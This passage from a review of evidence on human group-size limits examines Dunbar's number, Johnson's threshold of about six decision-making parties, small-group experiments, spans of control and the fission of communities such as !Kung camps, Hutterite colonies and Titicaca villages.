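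Burgess and Dunbar (2024), in *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data*, found that groups who edit a Wikipedia page together cluster around four and eight members. They consider both sizes consistent with the usual series of social circles, although eight lies between the circles of 5 and 15.

Combining circles of friends with camps and tribes in one series hides the fact that circles of friends overlap. The 50 members of a camp all belong to one group, but each resident of a city has a different circle of 50 friends. These overlapping circles can connect millions of people even if none of them knows more than 150 of the others.

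### The dispute over the regression

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with newer methods and more data, covering 71 species for the neocortex and up to 142 for the whole brain. Related species tend to share inherited traits, so treating them as independent cases can exaggerate the evidence. They used two statistical methods that allow for shared ancestry. One predicted average human group sizes of 69 to 109, and the other 16 to 42. The model they considered the best test gave 69, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 292. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size this way. They also pointed out that the calculation predicts an average, although people usually quote Dunbar's number as a maximum.

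Dunbar replied in The Conversation that Lindenfors and colleagues had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares assumes that researchers know each species' brain size exactly. When they don't, the fitted line is too flat and predicts groups that are too small for a species with a brain like ours. Dunbar preferred reduced major axis regression, which allows for errors in both brain size and group size. From the same data, he obtained a group size of 71 with least squares and 158 with reduced major axis. But Lindenfors and colleagues reported in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* (The Conversation, 2021) that reduced major axis predicted 290 people from their larger dataset, or 404 if they included only monkeys and apes. They thought the method overcorrected the slope and did not endorse either figure.

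In a further defence, Dunbar's *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* (2023) divided primates into four "grades", each with its own steeper line, and argued that only the line for apes should apply to humans. That line predicts a group size of 152, but it appears to include humans among its data points, so the observed human figure helped to produce the prediction. His separate equation for apes alone gives about 140, which is still close to 150, but it is based on only four genera: gibbons, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees.

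| Source | Data and method | Predicted group size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar (1993) | 36 genera, reduced major axis | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | 71 species, preferred model | 69 | 4–292 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Same variables, second method | 16 | 2–128 |
| The Conversation | All primates, reduced major axis | 290 | 226–372 |
| The Conversation | Monkeys and apes, reduced major axis | 404 | 301–543 |
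| Dunbar (2023) | Original data, least squares | 82 | 56–122 |
| Dunbar (2023) | Original data, reduced major axis | 132 | None given |
| Dunbar (2023) | Apes and humans, least squares | 152 | 100–228 |

The two sides also disagree about what the interval should measure. A narrow interval covers only uncertainty about the line's position, while a wider one also allows for the scatter of individual species around it. For Dunbar's least-squares estimate of 82, the narrow interval is 56 to 122 and the wide one is 26 to 246. Dunbar argued for the narrow interval because he wanted to predict the average human group size, not the size of every human group. But the points on his graph are already averages, and they still scatter around the line. The human average could also lie some distance from it, so the wide interval is appropriate. Even with Dunbar's own data, the line is therefore compatible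 with an average human group of 30 people or 240.

Brain size and group size are probably related among primates. According to Dunbar's 2024 article, all but five of more than 50 published analyses found that brain size predicts group size. Lindenfors and colleagues respond that most replications used the same brain data, so they are not 50 independent confirmations. Their earlier paper, *Whatever you want* (2019), showed that results in this field can change with the data and the other variables in the model. An effect of male group size appeared in some analyses but not others, although female group size remained statistically significant. Even if the relationship is real, it may be too loose to predict the group size of one unusual species.

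### From brain capacity to time and stress

*Dunbar's number*, an essay on the website Cognition and Culture, observes that brain size has almost disappeared from Dunbar's more recent writing on friendship, which emphasises time and emotional bonding. Dunbar argues that people in most societies can spend no more than about 20 per cent of their waking time on face-to-face interaction. If so, many people run out of time for new friends before they run out of mental capacity.

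Dunbar, in *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates* (2025), describes two pressures that pull animal groups apart. Animals drift away from each other when some want to rest while others are still feeding, and the stress of living close together lowers females' fertility. The first is largely a failure of coordination, while the second is closer to a conflict of interests. In mammals with simple social arrangements, the loss of fertility limits groups to about five adult females, which among primates means 15 to 20 animals in total. Dunbar argues that primates in larger groups overcame these pressures through alliances, more grooming, chains of friends of friends and, eventually, demanding mental skills for managing weaker relationships.

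*On the forces that bind us* (van Leeuwen and Roth, 2025) proposes that tolerance, shared culture and dominance can also hold a group together by reducing uncertainty about how others will behave. In his response, *Unpacking social complexity* (2025), Dunbar attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings of his hypothesis. *Social Physics* (2026), a broad statement of that field's aims, describes the sizes and universality of the layers as debated, but the scarcity of time, attention and brain capacity as a robust finding.

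### Cooperation beyond personal acquaintance

Foragers live in small camps but interact with many people outside them. Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, interviewed Ache people in South America and Hadza people in East Africa about their dealings with particular adults of the same sex, covering 1,201 pairs across 62 bands. Depending on the activity, two randomly chosen adults had a 5 to 29 per cent chance of interacting in a given year. In a population with 300 other adults of the same sex, a person would share an activity with roughly 15 to 87 of them each year, and presumably with many more over a lifetime.

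The anthropologist Douglas Bird and colleagues (2019) make this point in the subtitle of their paper on hunter-gatherer groups, "Foragers do not live in small-scale societies". This evidence counts against the popular picture of ancestral humans who dealt only with a small, closed band. It does not refute Dunbar, because an occasional hunting partner from another band need not be a close friend. Dunbar described camps with changing membership in 1993, and he cites the paper by Bird and colleagues in support of his layers.

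How foragers deal with these more distant people matters more for the limits on integration. Hill and colleagues found that ritual relationships raised the rate of interaction more than kinship did. Two people who share a ritual can know how to treat each other even if they have seldom met. In *What human trust networks reveal about cognitive mechanisms of group cohesion* (2025), Acedo-Carmona and Gomila draw on their studies in northern Ghana and Mexico, where people cooperated more with those they did not personally trust when the trusted members of separate cliques trusted one another. They concluded that such networks set no maximum group size.

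A limit on personal relationships restricts only groups whose members all need to know one another. Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number* (2011), criticised Dunbar for neglecting the practices and institutions people develop to get around such limits. Dunbar's own examples illustrate the objection. A company of 150 soldiers belongs to an army of many thousands, where soldiers can obey an officer they have never met because the insignia show the officer's rank. Dunbar also cited the anthropologist Anthony Forge, who argued that New Guinea communities of more than about 150 people could stay together only if they developed formal roles.

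Personal acquaintance still helps people predict what others will do, and it gives them a reason to behave well towards people they will meet again. A larger group has to achieve both in other ways. Rules and schedules can often make behaviour predictable, but the incentive to behave well is harder to replace, because someone who cheats a stranger may never see them again. A large group may need courts, police or strong shared loyalties to deal with cheats, even when its members coordinate easily.

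## Laboratory groups and surveys of organisations

Counts of friends don't show how many people can reach a decision together. From the 1950s, psychologists studied this by giving small groups problems to solve while varying the number of members, the communication channels between them and whether anyone was in charge. Other researchers counted the managers and subordinates in firms and public agencies. Johnson found the number six in both kinds of research.

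### The threshold of about six

Johnson took his laboratory evidence from a 1974 review by Cummings, Huber and Arendt. He plotted results from a series of experiments against group size and saw a threshold at about six members. Leaders emerged most often in groups of six. In larger groups without leaders, members agreed less and were less satisfied with the group's performance. In groups of fewer than six, decisions improved as size increased, and groups without a leader sometimes did better than groups with one.

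The plot combines different measures from different experiments, so it doesn't show any one thing changing abruptly at six. In 1970 the psychologists Richard Hackman and Neil Vidmar had students work in groups of two to seven on three 15-minute tasks. Group size had almost no effect on performance but strongly affected satisfaction. Pairs were the most satisfied, and dissatisfaction rose roughly in a straight line as groups grew. The popular "ideal" team size of 4.6 also comes from this experiment. According to CNN Money's *The power of number 4.6* (2006), the figure came from asking participants whether their group was too small or too large for the task. It therefore describes the size people found comfortable, which may not be the most productive.

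*The effects of differing spatial arrangements on problem solving groups* reports a similar pattern among 240 psychology students, who worked on a desert survival problem in groups of three, five, seven or nine. Members of larger groups were less satisfied, competed more and saw less chance for everyone to contribute equally. The prediction that satisfaction would peak in groups of five failed, as did the predictions about solution quality, speed and agreement.

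The group size that performs best depends on the task. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which students solved puzzles by working out which number each letter stood for. Groups of three to five beat the best of an equal number of people working alone, but groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. In a 1953 experiment summarised in *Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size*, however, groups of 12 or 13 Air Force officers wrote better decisions than groups of six to eight. A puzzle may need only one person to see the answer, while a written decision can benefit from knowledge that only some members have.

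Johnson suggested that the threshold might come from limits on individual minds. The psychologist George Miller had reported in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, and can reliably sort stimuli that differ in one quality, such as pitch, into only about seven categories. But members of a meeting don't have to memorise each other, and Johnson's own measure of load for a group of six is 15 pairs, well above seven. Miller's two limits also apply to different things. The limit on memory applies to the number of familiar chunks, which can each contain a lot of information, while the limit on judgement applies to the amount of information. Miller suspected that the match between them was a coincidence, and there is little reason to treat Johnson's similar threshold differently.

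Limited speaking time is a simpler explanation. In an hour's meeting, six people can speak for ten minutes each and twelve people for five. The encyclopedia article *Group Size* puts the limit for easy, spontaneous conversation at five or six people. If taking turns is the problem, larger groups should do better when everyone can contribute at once. *The effects of numerical and logical group size on computer-mediated idea generation* (1995) found that they did. When group members had varied backgrounds or knowledge, even the average contribution per person increased with group size. However, people can produce ideas in parallel without agreeing on any of them, so this result shows only that a better communication channel raises the limit on contributing.

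### Lost coordination and lost effort

Larger groups can also do worse because their members try less hard. The French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope together each pull less than they would alone. Ingham and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann effect*, repeated the test with up to six people. Average effort fell when a second and third person joined, then levelled off. They then had participants pull alone while accomplices behind them only pretended to pull. Effort still fell as the apparent group grew, so some of the loss came from lower motivation rather than bad timing.

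Something similar may happen at work. Wharton Magazine's *Is Your Team Too Big?* describes Jennifer Mueller's research on 238 workers in 26 teams of three to 20 members, which found that people in larger teams performed worse. But managers may give larger teams harder work, which would also make people in those teams look less effective.

Even two people can lose more by coordinating than they gain. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2020) describes an experiment in which 195 people classified photographs of wild animals in Mozambique on an online platform. Participants practised individually for half an hour, then worked alone or in pairs for 45 minutes. Some had practised on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart and appeared throughout the main test.

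Pairs worked more slowly, and discussion improved accuracy only for the hardest judgement, identifying the species. It helped with that judgement when one person had practised on antelopes and the other had not. When both had practised on antelopes, pairs improved their accuracy by an average of 24 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for similarly trained people working alone. The task was poorly suited to teamwork because each photograph could go to a different person, whereas families who share a waterhole can't divide up their decisions as easily.

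### Who can talk to whom

Around 1950, Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt kept group size constant and varied which members could communicate with each other. In Leavitt's best-known experiment, five people sat around a table with partitions between them and passed notes through slots. Each had a card with several symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. In the "wheel", four members could write only to the fifth, who acted as a hub. In the "circle", each member could write to two neighbours.

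The wheel was faster and produced fewer mistakes. Its members can solve the problem with eight notes, four to send information to the hub and four to send back the answer. They nearly always named the person at the hub as their leader, although nobody had appointed one. But the people around the edge enjoyed the task less than members of the circle did.

*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, by Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon (1955), separated the effect of communication channels on a group's work from their effect on how the group organises. When all members could write to each other, groups often struggled to settle on a procedure. Groups that settled on one by creating their own hub worked about as efficiently as groups in a wheel network. The extra channels therefore did no lasting harm, but groups had to decide how to use them.

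The hub's advantage depended on the problems being easy. Marvin Shaw's 1964 review found that groups with more open networks were usually faster on harder problems, such as arithmetic word problems. Shaw argued that messages and demands overloaded the person at the hub. A hub in a group of five has only four partners, so a superior can be overloaded with fewer than six subordinates.

### Hierarchies under test

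Rocco Carzo and John Yanouzas (1969) compared two organisations of 15 people. In the flat one, a single executive directed the other 14. In the tall one, every superior had two subordinates, which produced four levels. Johnson cited the better performance of the tall organisation as evidence that 14 subordinates are too many. *Structure and Performance* (Dalton, Fielding and colleagues, 1978) reports that the two structures took about the same time to complete decisions, although the flat one needed more time to resolve conflicts and coordinate. The tall one earned more profit and a better return on revenue. Because the experiment changed the span of control and the number of levels together, it can't show which of them mattered. Neither organisation had a span of six, so the experiment also provides no evidence that six is ideal.

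Flatter structures did better in other tests. In *Business Gaming for Organizational Research*, firms of about 15 men made products from punched cards and competed in a common market. In the first three competitions, a simple structure worked better than a more complex hierarchy. Dalton and colleagues also cite a field study in which salespeople were more effective in flat organisations, but they concluded that nobody could yet say how the number of levels affects performance.

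A simulation with 64 groups of business students suggests one reason for the disagreement. *The Impact of Hierarchical and Egalitarian Organization Structure on Group Decision Making* found that hierarchical groups earned a lower return overall than egalitarian groups, took longer to make decisions and enjoyed the task less. But they earned more when sacrifices by individual members gave the group a competitive advantage. Authority may have helped in those cases by settling who should make the sacrifice, a problem that comes more from conflicting interests than from a lack of information.

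Jin and Levis (1990), in *Effects of Organizational Structure on Performance*, tested two team structures under time pressure. Fifteen teams of two people and one computer-played member defended simulated ships against enemy aircraft. In one structure, three equals each guarded a sector and consulted one another about aircraft where the sectors overlapped. In the other, two subordinates each guarded half the area and had to wait for a supervisor's orders about aircraft in the overlap.

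Accuracy usually varied less between hierarchical teams, where individuals had less freedom to act on their own, than between teams of equals. But accuracy began to fall sharply at about 62 seconds for the task in hierarchical teams, compared with 59 seconds in teams of equals. This difference is much smaller than the variation between teams, so it is weak evidence that hierarchies fail sooner. In hierarchical teams, communication fell sharply at the same time pressure as accuracy. As Jin and Levis had predicted, people under pressure tended to look after their own sectors and coordinate less.

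Danger does not necessarily make people concentrate authority in a leader either. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, showed 78 Navy students a recording of a supposed partner of higher or lower rank, and told some of them to expect tear gas. The students then judged which of two patterns contained more white. When they disagreed with their partner, lower-ranking students kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time without the threat and 41 per cent with it, while higher-ranking students kept theirs 73 and 60 per cent of the time. Both groups listened more under stress, but they were in teams of two, so nobody had to weigh many people's opinions.

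### Strangers for an hour

Laboratory experiments can show what causes what. If researchers randomly assign people to a wheel or a circle, differences in personality or wealth are unlikely to explain why the wheel finishes first. Limits on attention and speaking time probably also apply in a village meeting, where people can only listen to one speaker at a time.

But an hour-long experiment with strangers leaves out most of what holds a society together or divides it. A National Academies text describes the usual laboratory model of a group as a jury, whose members have similar information, no established organisation and a duty to agree. Villagers, by contrast, have relatives, debts, property and old grudges. Participants in a business game can't pass their positions on to their children, and they don't lose their homes if they leave. Laboratory experiments therefore tend to understate conflicts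 of interest.

They may also overstate the difficulty of coordination. Strangers have no customs to follow and don't know whose judgement to trust, while people who have lived together for years can settle many questions without discussing them. Even the pairs in the wildlife experiment became faster with practice.

These experiments also do not test the step from six people to six families or clans. Having to take any compromise back to relatives could lower the number of parties that can agree, but clans with experienced representatives and established procedures might manage more than six. The only evidence for the step is Johnson's ethnographic data.

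### How many subordinates a superior has

Surveys of working organisations cover people with careers, pay and lasting relationships. Johnson collected several counts of the span of control.

| Organisations | What researchers counted | Average | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 52 organisations around Birmingham, England | Chief executive's direct subordinates | 6.08 | 2–14 |
| 53 US state and territorial employment agencies | Major subdivisions of each agency | 6.6 | 2–13 |
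| Eight subchiefs' territories in Basutoland, 1938 | Local communities under each subchief | 5.13 | 2–11 |
| Prefecture-level administration in late imperial China | Units under each prefecture-level unit | 5 to 6 | 1–24 |

The averages are very similar for such different organisations. The Birmingham sample included car makers, shops and municipal departments with 251 to 16,500 employees, and the US agencies had 50 to 9,078. But individual counts varied a lot. The standard deviation in Birmingham was about three, so a chief executive with three or nine direct subordinates was not unusual. Many of these counts also cover only the top of an organisation, and a factory supervisor may direct far more people.

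The average span may not be the best one. Dalton and colleagues found very few studies that compared span with performance, and none for manual workers. In one study, engineers in groups with wider spans performed better. The similarity between a span of six and a committee of six may also be a coincidence, since a superior can deal with each subordinate separately.

The range in China shows how much the span can depend on the job. Johnson cites research by the anthropologist G. William Skinner, who found that spans were wide in the core regions, where the formal administration did little except collect taxes and left most other business to political arrangements outside it. Spans were narrow near the edges of regions, where officials also had to keep control of areas at risk of military trouble. A superior can quickly check a tax payment against a quota, but a possible revolt requires attention,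 judgement and repeated reports.

Modern organisations show the same relationship between complex tasks and narrow spans. Dalton and colleagues describe a distinction by the management researcher William Ouchi that helps explain it. A manager can either supervise people's behaviour, which requires watching them and understanding how they do the work, or measure their output. If a worker has to produce 142 units a day, the manager only needs to count them. A manager with 40 hours a week for supervision can have 20 subordinates if each needs two hours, but only five if each needs eight.

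### The administrative share as organisations grow

Larger modern organisations have more administrators, but administrators generally make up a smaller share of their staff, according to Johnson's summary of findings by the sociologist Peter Blau. If larger groups are harder to coordinate, one might expect that share to grow instead. Blau found that larger organisations have more departments, ranks and specialities, and that this greater variety requires more administrators to coordinate it. But the number of departments, ranks and specialities rises more slowly as size increases.

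Johnson saw that this appears to contradict scalar stress. He answered that larger organisations also have larger units, as Blau had found, so the number of units that have to coordinate rises more slowly than the number of people. On this account, large bureaucracies have rulers but still group people into larger units, as !Kung camps do.

Newer data support Blau's result. In *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) estimated how the number of managers changes with the number of employees. They fitted a power law, in which managers are proportional to employees raised to an exponent. An exponent below one means that the share of managers falls as organisations grow. They found exponents of 0.94 for 121 US federal agencies, 0.91 for 802 Norwegian companies and 0.72 for 2,759 South Korean companies, with universities in between. If a company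 with 100 employees has ten managers, these exponents predict about 81 managers for a Norwegian company with 1,000 employees and 52 for a South Korean one.

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of clashes between members, such as duplicated work or personal conflict. An organisation can tolerate a clash, pay a manager to deal with it or put the two people in separate departments. Without departments, clashes rise with the number of pairs, and so does the number of managers needed. In one example, any two people have a 20 per cent chance of clashing, and each manager can handle ten clashes and costs half of what an average worker produces. The cost of managers would then equal the entire output at about 200 workers.

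With departments, the number of managers needs to grow only in proportion to staff. The basic model therefore explains a constant share of managers better than a falling one, which would require a further reduction in the need for managers as organisations grow. Industries with a wider variety of occupations also had more managers than their size predicted, and the same pattern was weaker among federal agencies.

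The share of everyone's time spent on coordination may not fall with the share of managers, because other staff also attend meetings and answer messages. Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs*, cite a survey in which university faculty spent about 45 per cent of their working week on coordination and administration. They studied Wikipedia, where they could measure both discussion among equals and administrators' work.

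Discussion and reversals of other people's edits grew faster than the number of contributors to a page, with exponents of about 1.3. Activity by administrators and by bots, which enforce simple rules automatically, grew more slowly than the number of contributors, with exponents of about 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. A page with ten times as many contributors would therefore have about 20 times as much discussion, eight times as much activity by administrators and five times as much by bots. If these trends continued, contributors would reverse one edit in three on a page with about 16,500 contributors, and every edit on a page with about 640,000.

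Discussion grew much more slowly than the number of possible pairs, which rises about a hundredfold when the number of contributors rises tenfold. One reason is that Yoon and colleagues counted everyone who had ever edited a page, including people active years apart, so most contributors never met. They also found that Wikipedia's contributors formed clusters and mostly interacted within them. These clusters were something like departments, although nobody had assigned people to them. The number of clusters grew more slowly than the number of contributors, and the number of administrators and bots rose almost in step with the number of clusters.

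## Communities that split or reorganised as they grew

Johnson's idea that a family or clan can count as one party comes from studies of communities, where people live together for months or years and share food and land. Anthropologists and archaeologists have described communities that split, regrouped or accepted a leader as they grew.

### Disputes in !Kung camps

The anthropologist Richard Lee reported how often serious disputes broke out in !Kung camps of different sizes. Dobe and Mahopa, with 40 to 60 people, had three or four a year. /Xai/xai, with 100 to 150 people, had about 26 a year. That is 6.5 to 8.7 times as many, and Johnson used the average, 7.6. /Xai/xai had only about 2.5 times as many people, so disputes rose much faster than population.

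Johnson then asked which kind of unit best predicted the increase. Seven extended families in two camps at Dobe had averaged 11.4 people, so he estimated that a camp of 40 would contain 3.5 such families and a camp of 100 would contain 8.7. That gives 4.4 and 33.5 pairs of families, a ratio of 1 to 7.6. For camps of 60 and 150 people, the same calculation gives 1 to 7.3. He averaged the two ratios and repeated the calculation for smaller units.

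| Unit counted | Pairs in a camp of 40 | Pairs in a camp of 100 | Average predicted ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extended families | 4.4 | 33.5 | 1 to 7.44 |
| Nuclear families | 62.6 | 411.7 | 1 to 6.56 |
| Adults (71% of the camp) | 389 | 2,485 | 1 to 6.37 |
| All individuals | 780 | 4,950 | 1 to 6.33 |

The prediction from extended families was 2 per cent below the observed ratio, and the prediction from individuals was 17 per cent below it. Johnson concluded that extended families were the units that had to agree in large camps.

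The test is too weak to support that conclusion. When a camp contains many units, the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of its size, so a camp 2.5 times as large should have slightly more than 6.25 times as many disputes, whichever unit is counted. The expected ratio is higher for extended families only because a small camp contains so few of them. If the small camps had 3.5 disputes a year, /Xai/xai should have had 26 if disputes arise between extended families and 22 if they arise between individuals. That is one dispute every 14 days or one every 16 or 17 days, and Lee's figure of about one every two weeks is not precise enough to tell the two apart.

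The uncertainty about camp sizes matters even more. Johnson compared the low estimates for the camps with each other, and did the same with the high estimates. But the small camps could have had 60 people while /Xai/xai had 100, or 40 while /Xai/xai had 150. Between those two cases, the predicted ratio runs from about 1:3 to about 1:18 if it is based on extended families, and from 1:2.8 to 1:14 if it is based on individuals, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

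Lee's figures count against the simplest alternative, that disputes rise in proportion to population, which would give a ratio of 1 to 2.5, or 1 to 3.75 at most. But with only two camp sizes to compare, the figures could fit many other rules in which disputes rise faster than population. /Xai/xai may also have differed from the smaller camps in other ways, such as how long people stayed or how much food they could find nearby.

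As a further check, Johnson estimated that a camp of 125 people at /Xai/xai would have about 11 extended families. Eleven nuclear families would make a camp of about 40 people, and 11 adults a camp of about 15. These are close to the sizes at which !Kung camps differed in structure. Camps of about 15 people consisted of nuclear families, while in camps of 35 to 45 people the nuclear families formed extended ones. The match supports the idea that people regroup when there are too many parties, but at about 11 parties rather than six.

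### Families and clans as single parties

The !Kung groups that Johnson tabulated averaged two to four smaller units each, whatever their size. A nuclear family had about two adults, an extended family had three nuclear families, and a large camp had three or four extended families. No group had more than six units. Johnson took this pattern as a sign of sequential hierarchy.

Johnson could only guess how this worked in practice. If each family settled its own view first, most people would hear only the outcome of other families' discussions, which would greatly reduce the information they had to deal with. If so, fieldworkers should find that people talk less and quarrel more with distant relatives than with close ones, but he had no such observations.

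Families may also come in these sizes for reasons unrelated to decision-making. A couple living with two married children and their spouses forms an extended family of three nuclear families, whether or not this helps the camp make decisions. Johnson acknowledged that labour needs and landholding rules affect household size. A constant number of units is therefore consistent with sequential hierarchy, but it isn't direct evidence of it.

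Clans in highland New Guinea are much larger units. Johnson compared 12 societies whose political units each contained several clans, whose members could not marry each other. Among the Maring, a political unit had about five clans of 40 people, or 200 in all. Among the Chimbu, it had nearly four clans of 650 people, or 2,400 in all. The 12 societies averaged 4.2 clans per political unit, with a range of 1.2 to 7.5.

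The number of clans per political unit varied much less than population did. The standard deviation was 39 per cent of the average for the number of clans and 86 per cent for the size of political units. Johnson thought the number of clans varied very little, but that is an overstatement, since the highest figure is six times the lowest. He calculated this number by dividing the average size of a political unit by the average size of a clan, so the figures hide any differences between political units in the same society.

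These political units were poorly integrated in other ways. Warfare was common in the region, and the larger alliances were highly unstable. Having fewer parties may make an agreement easier to reach, but a clan that expects to gain from breaking it can still do so. The New Guinea groups also had big-men, so Johnson suggested they might be near the upper limit of what settled communities could manage without standing rulers.

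A comparison of two South American peoples gives better evidence that nested units help. *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression* (Alberti 2014) describes Carneiro's comparison of the Yanomama, whose villages split when they grow beyond about 200 people, with the Kayapó, whose villages reach 600 to 800. Carneiro attributed the difference to the Kayapó's nested social segments. Larger units go with larger villages here, as Johnson's idea requires, but the two peoples may differ in many other ways.

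Each further level adds rounds of discussion. Johnson expected this to matter less where food supplies were predictable, because people would have fewer difficult decisions. Alberti cites a formal model by Robert Reynolds in which nested levels speed up decisions by dividing a problem into parts. This helps only if people can solve the parts separately, as when each clan decides which of its own gardens to plant. The whole alliance has to decide together whether to go to war.

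### Ritual in large villages

Johnson's main example of ceremony as a response to growth comes from the anthropologist Daniel Gross's 1979 account of several peoples of central Brazil. They spent most of the year foraging in small nomadic groups, then gathered for the rainy season to grow crops in villages of up to 1,400 people. They were politically egalitarian but had an elaborate village life, with age sets, men's societies, moieties (divisions of the community, usually two) and formal friendships.

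As soon as the villagers finished one ceremony, they often began preparing for the next. The small foraging groups had little of this social organisation, and ceremonies tended to fade in villages that lost many residents. This comparison is more informative than one between two different peoples, because the same people had more ritual when they lived in larger groups. But they also farmed in the rainy season, so ceremonies may have depended on food supply as well as group size.

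Ritual could reduce the work of living together. Special clothing shows which group a person belongs to, so others know how to behave without asking. Groups that first organised for ceremonies can do other jobs too. The !Kung believed that their curing ceremonies worked better with more participants. Johnson noted that this left fewer people to find food, and so fewer whose work needed coordinating. Men's societies and age sets can also give people allies outside their own families, which may make a quarrel less likely to divide the village along family lines.

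If larger family units and ritual can substitute for each other, villages with larger units should need less ritual. Johnson found an example in early European farming villages. Bylany, in what is now the Czech Republic, averaged about 17 nuclear families, grouped into seven extended families. Villages of its type left few if any ritual objects. Many villages in south-eastern Europe had similar populations but smaller households, and archaeologists have found many figurines there. The contrast fits the prediction, but the regions also had different cultural traditions, and figurines may not be a good measure of how much ritual people performed.

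The archaeologist Gary Feinman, in a chapter of Carballo's *Cooperation and Collective Action* (2013), discusses research by Michael Adler and Richard Wilshusen on 28 settled village societies, 22 of which had non-residential buildings where people from different households gathered. Small buildings generally had enough floor space for most or all of the adults in the group that used them. Large buildings, which served whole communities or several settlements, had less space per person, so only some adults could take part.

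The difference in floor space suggests that ritual doesn't always preserve equality. A ceremony that everyone attends can build trust among neighbours, but if only some people can enter the building, those people may also make decisions for everyone else. Larger communities tended to have the larger buildings, though Adler and Wilshusen found no exact community size at which the change occurred.

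### Hutterite colonies

The most detailed records of communities at the time they split come from Hutterite colonies in North America. Alberti analysed 297 colony sizes that a researcher named Olsen had compiled for the years 1878 to 1970. Of these, 96 were the sizes of colonies that were splitting, and 201 were the sizes of colonies just after a split. Alberti treated a split as a sign that scalar stress had become critical, and used logistic regression to estimate the probability of critical stress, p, in a colony of n members:

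p = 1 / (1 + e^(18.636 − 0.147n))

The probability reaches 50 per cent at 127 members (95 per cent confidence interval 122 to 132) and 99 per cent at 158 members (147 to 170). Alberti calls 99 per cent the maximum probability, although the curve continues to rise towards 100 per cent.

The threshold of 127 follows mostly from the choice of data. The colonies that were splitting averaged 167 members, and those that had just split averaged 84, almost exactly half. Any method that separates these two groups will place the boundary between them, and the midpoint is about 126. If Hutterite colonies always grew to 300 members and then split in half, the same method would give a critical size of about 225, even if nobody had been under any strain.

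All but three of the 96 splitting colonies had already grown past 127 members, and the largest had 251. Most colonies could evidently function above the supposed threshold for some time. The narrow confidence interval measures the precision of Alberti's boundary between the two groups of records, not how much the limit might vary between human communities. Measuring stress would require records of quarrels, slow decisions or departures in colonies of every size, including those with no plans to split.

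Hutterites also plan their splits. Since they regard 150 as a limit, the records may show when colonies followed a custom rather than when they could no longer agree. A colony may also have to wait until it can afford land and buildings for a new one. However, sizes ranged from 104 to 251, which suggests that colonies did not apply a strict numerical rule.

Both custom and stress may lead Hutterite colonies to split. Alberti quotes a colony leader who told the journalist Malcolm Gladwell that people in a colony that grows too large "become strangers to one another". Hutterites may therefore split to prevent problems that they expect or remember. In that case, the sizes at which they split show how large a colony they consider comfortable, which could be well below the largest they could sustain.

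Alberti also tried to connect the colonies to Johnson's threshold of six parties. Baptised married men vote on major policies and elect a council of five to seven, which brings its decisions back to them for approval. Alberti estimated that a colony had about 16 such men when it split and eight afterwards, which he considered close to six. But he calculated these numbers from colony size and average family size, so they add no independent evidence.

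Alberti then applied the curve to other societies. The best case is Jiangzhai, a village in Neolithic China that had an estimated 105 people in its early phase, 255 in its middle phase and 71 in its late phase. It had five oversized communal buildings in the middle phase and none in the other two. This supports a link between village size and communal buildings, but any threshold between 105 and 255 would fit equally well. The 20 more recent villages he tested provide little support, because all had such buildings, including four with only 75 to 100 people.

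### Villages beside Lake Titicaca

The archaeologist Matthew Bandy looked for signs of splitting in ancient Bolivian villages in *Fissioning, Scalar Stress, and Social Evolution in Early Village Societies* (2004). He had surveyed 98 square kilometres of the Taraco Peninsula, which extends into Lake Titicaca, for his dissertation, *Population and History in the Ancient Titicaca Basin* (2001). He used changes in pottery styles to date the growth and decline of villages from about 1500 BC.

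Villages on the Taraco Peninsula at first split before they grew beyond about 150 people, according to *Taraco Archaeological Project Report on 2003 Excavations at Kala Uyuni* (Bandy, Hastorf and colleagues, 2004). Around 800 BC they stopped splitting, and some grew to almost 450 people. Four villages of about 400 people each came to hold more than half the peninsula's population. At about the same time, a new religious tradition with public ceremonies, called Yaya Mama, appeared. At least three of the four large villages had their own ceremonial areas with sunken courts. Bandy and Hastorf suggested that these ceremonies held the larger villages together.

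There was no sign that any of the four villages ruled the others. In the next phase, the village of Kala Uyuni grew from about 360 people to about 900, while most of the older villages shrank. Bandy inferred that Kala Uyuni had gained control of the whole peninsula. The sequence suggests that people first responded to growth by splitting, then by holding public ceremonies, and only later by accepting rule by a central village. But even when no village ruled the others, each may still have had leaders of its own.

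The population figures are also rough. Alberti, citing Bandy's work, lists three villages on the lake that split when their estimated populations were 157, 186 and 277. If the largest estimate is right, 150 was not a firm limit. Archaeologists generally have to estimate a village's population from its area or its buildings, and a different assumption about how closely people lived would change all these numbers.

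A shortage of land could also explain why the villages stopped splitting. The peninsula already had more than eight people per square kilometre in the early period, compared with about one in another part of the Titicaca basin. Alberti cites Bandy and the archaeologist Brenda Bowser for other conditions that discourage splitting, including hostile neighbours and investments that people can't take with them. If the villagers had nowhere to go, they would have had to stay together whether or not ceremonies made it easier. Ritual might have been a result of larger villages rather than what made them possible. Both appeared at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which came first.

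Bandy later studied how long it took for large villages to appear after people settled to farm. He defined a large village as one with at least 300 people and an area of at least three hectares, a threshold that his work on splitting had suggested. Feinman reports that in 36 regions of the world, the delay ranged from almost no time to 4,000 years. In some regions, large villages never appeared. Where there is enough land, people can apparently keep living in small villages for a very long time, and population growth alone doesn't force them to reorganise.

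### Large settlements without evident rulers

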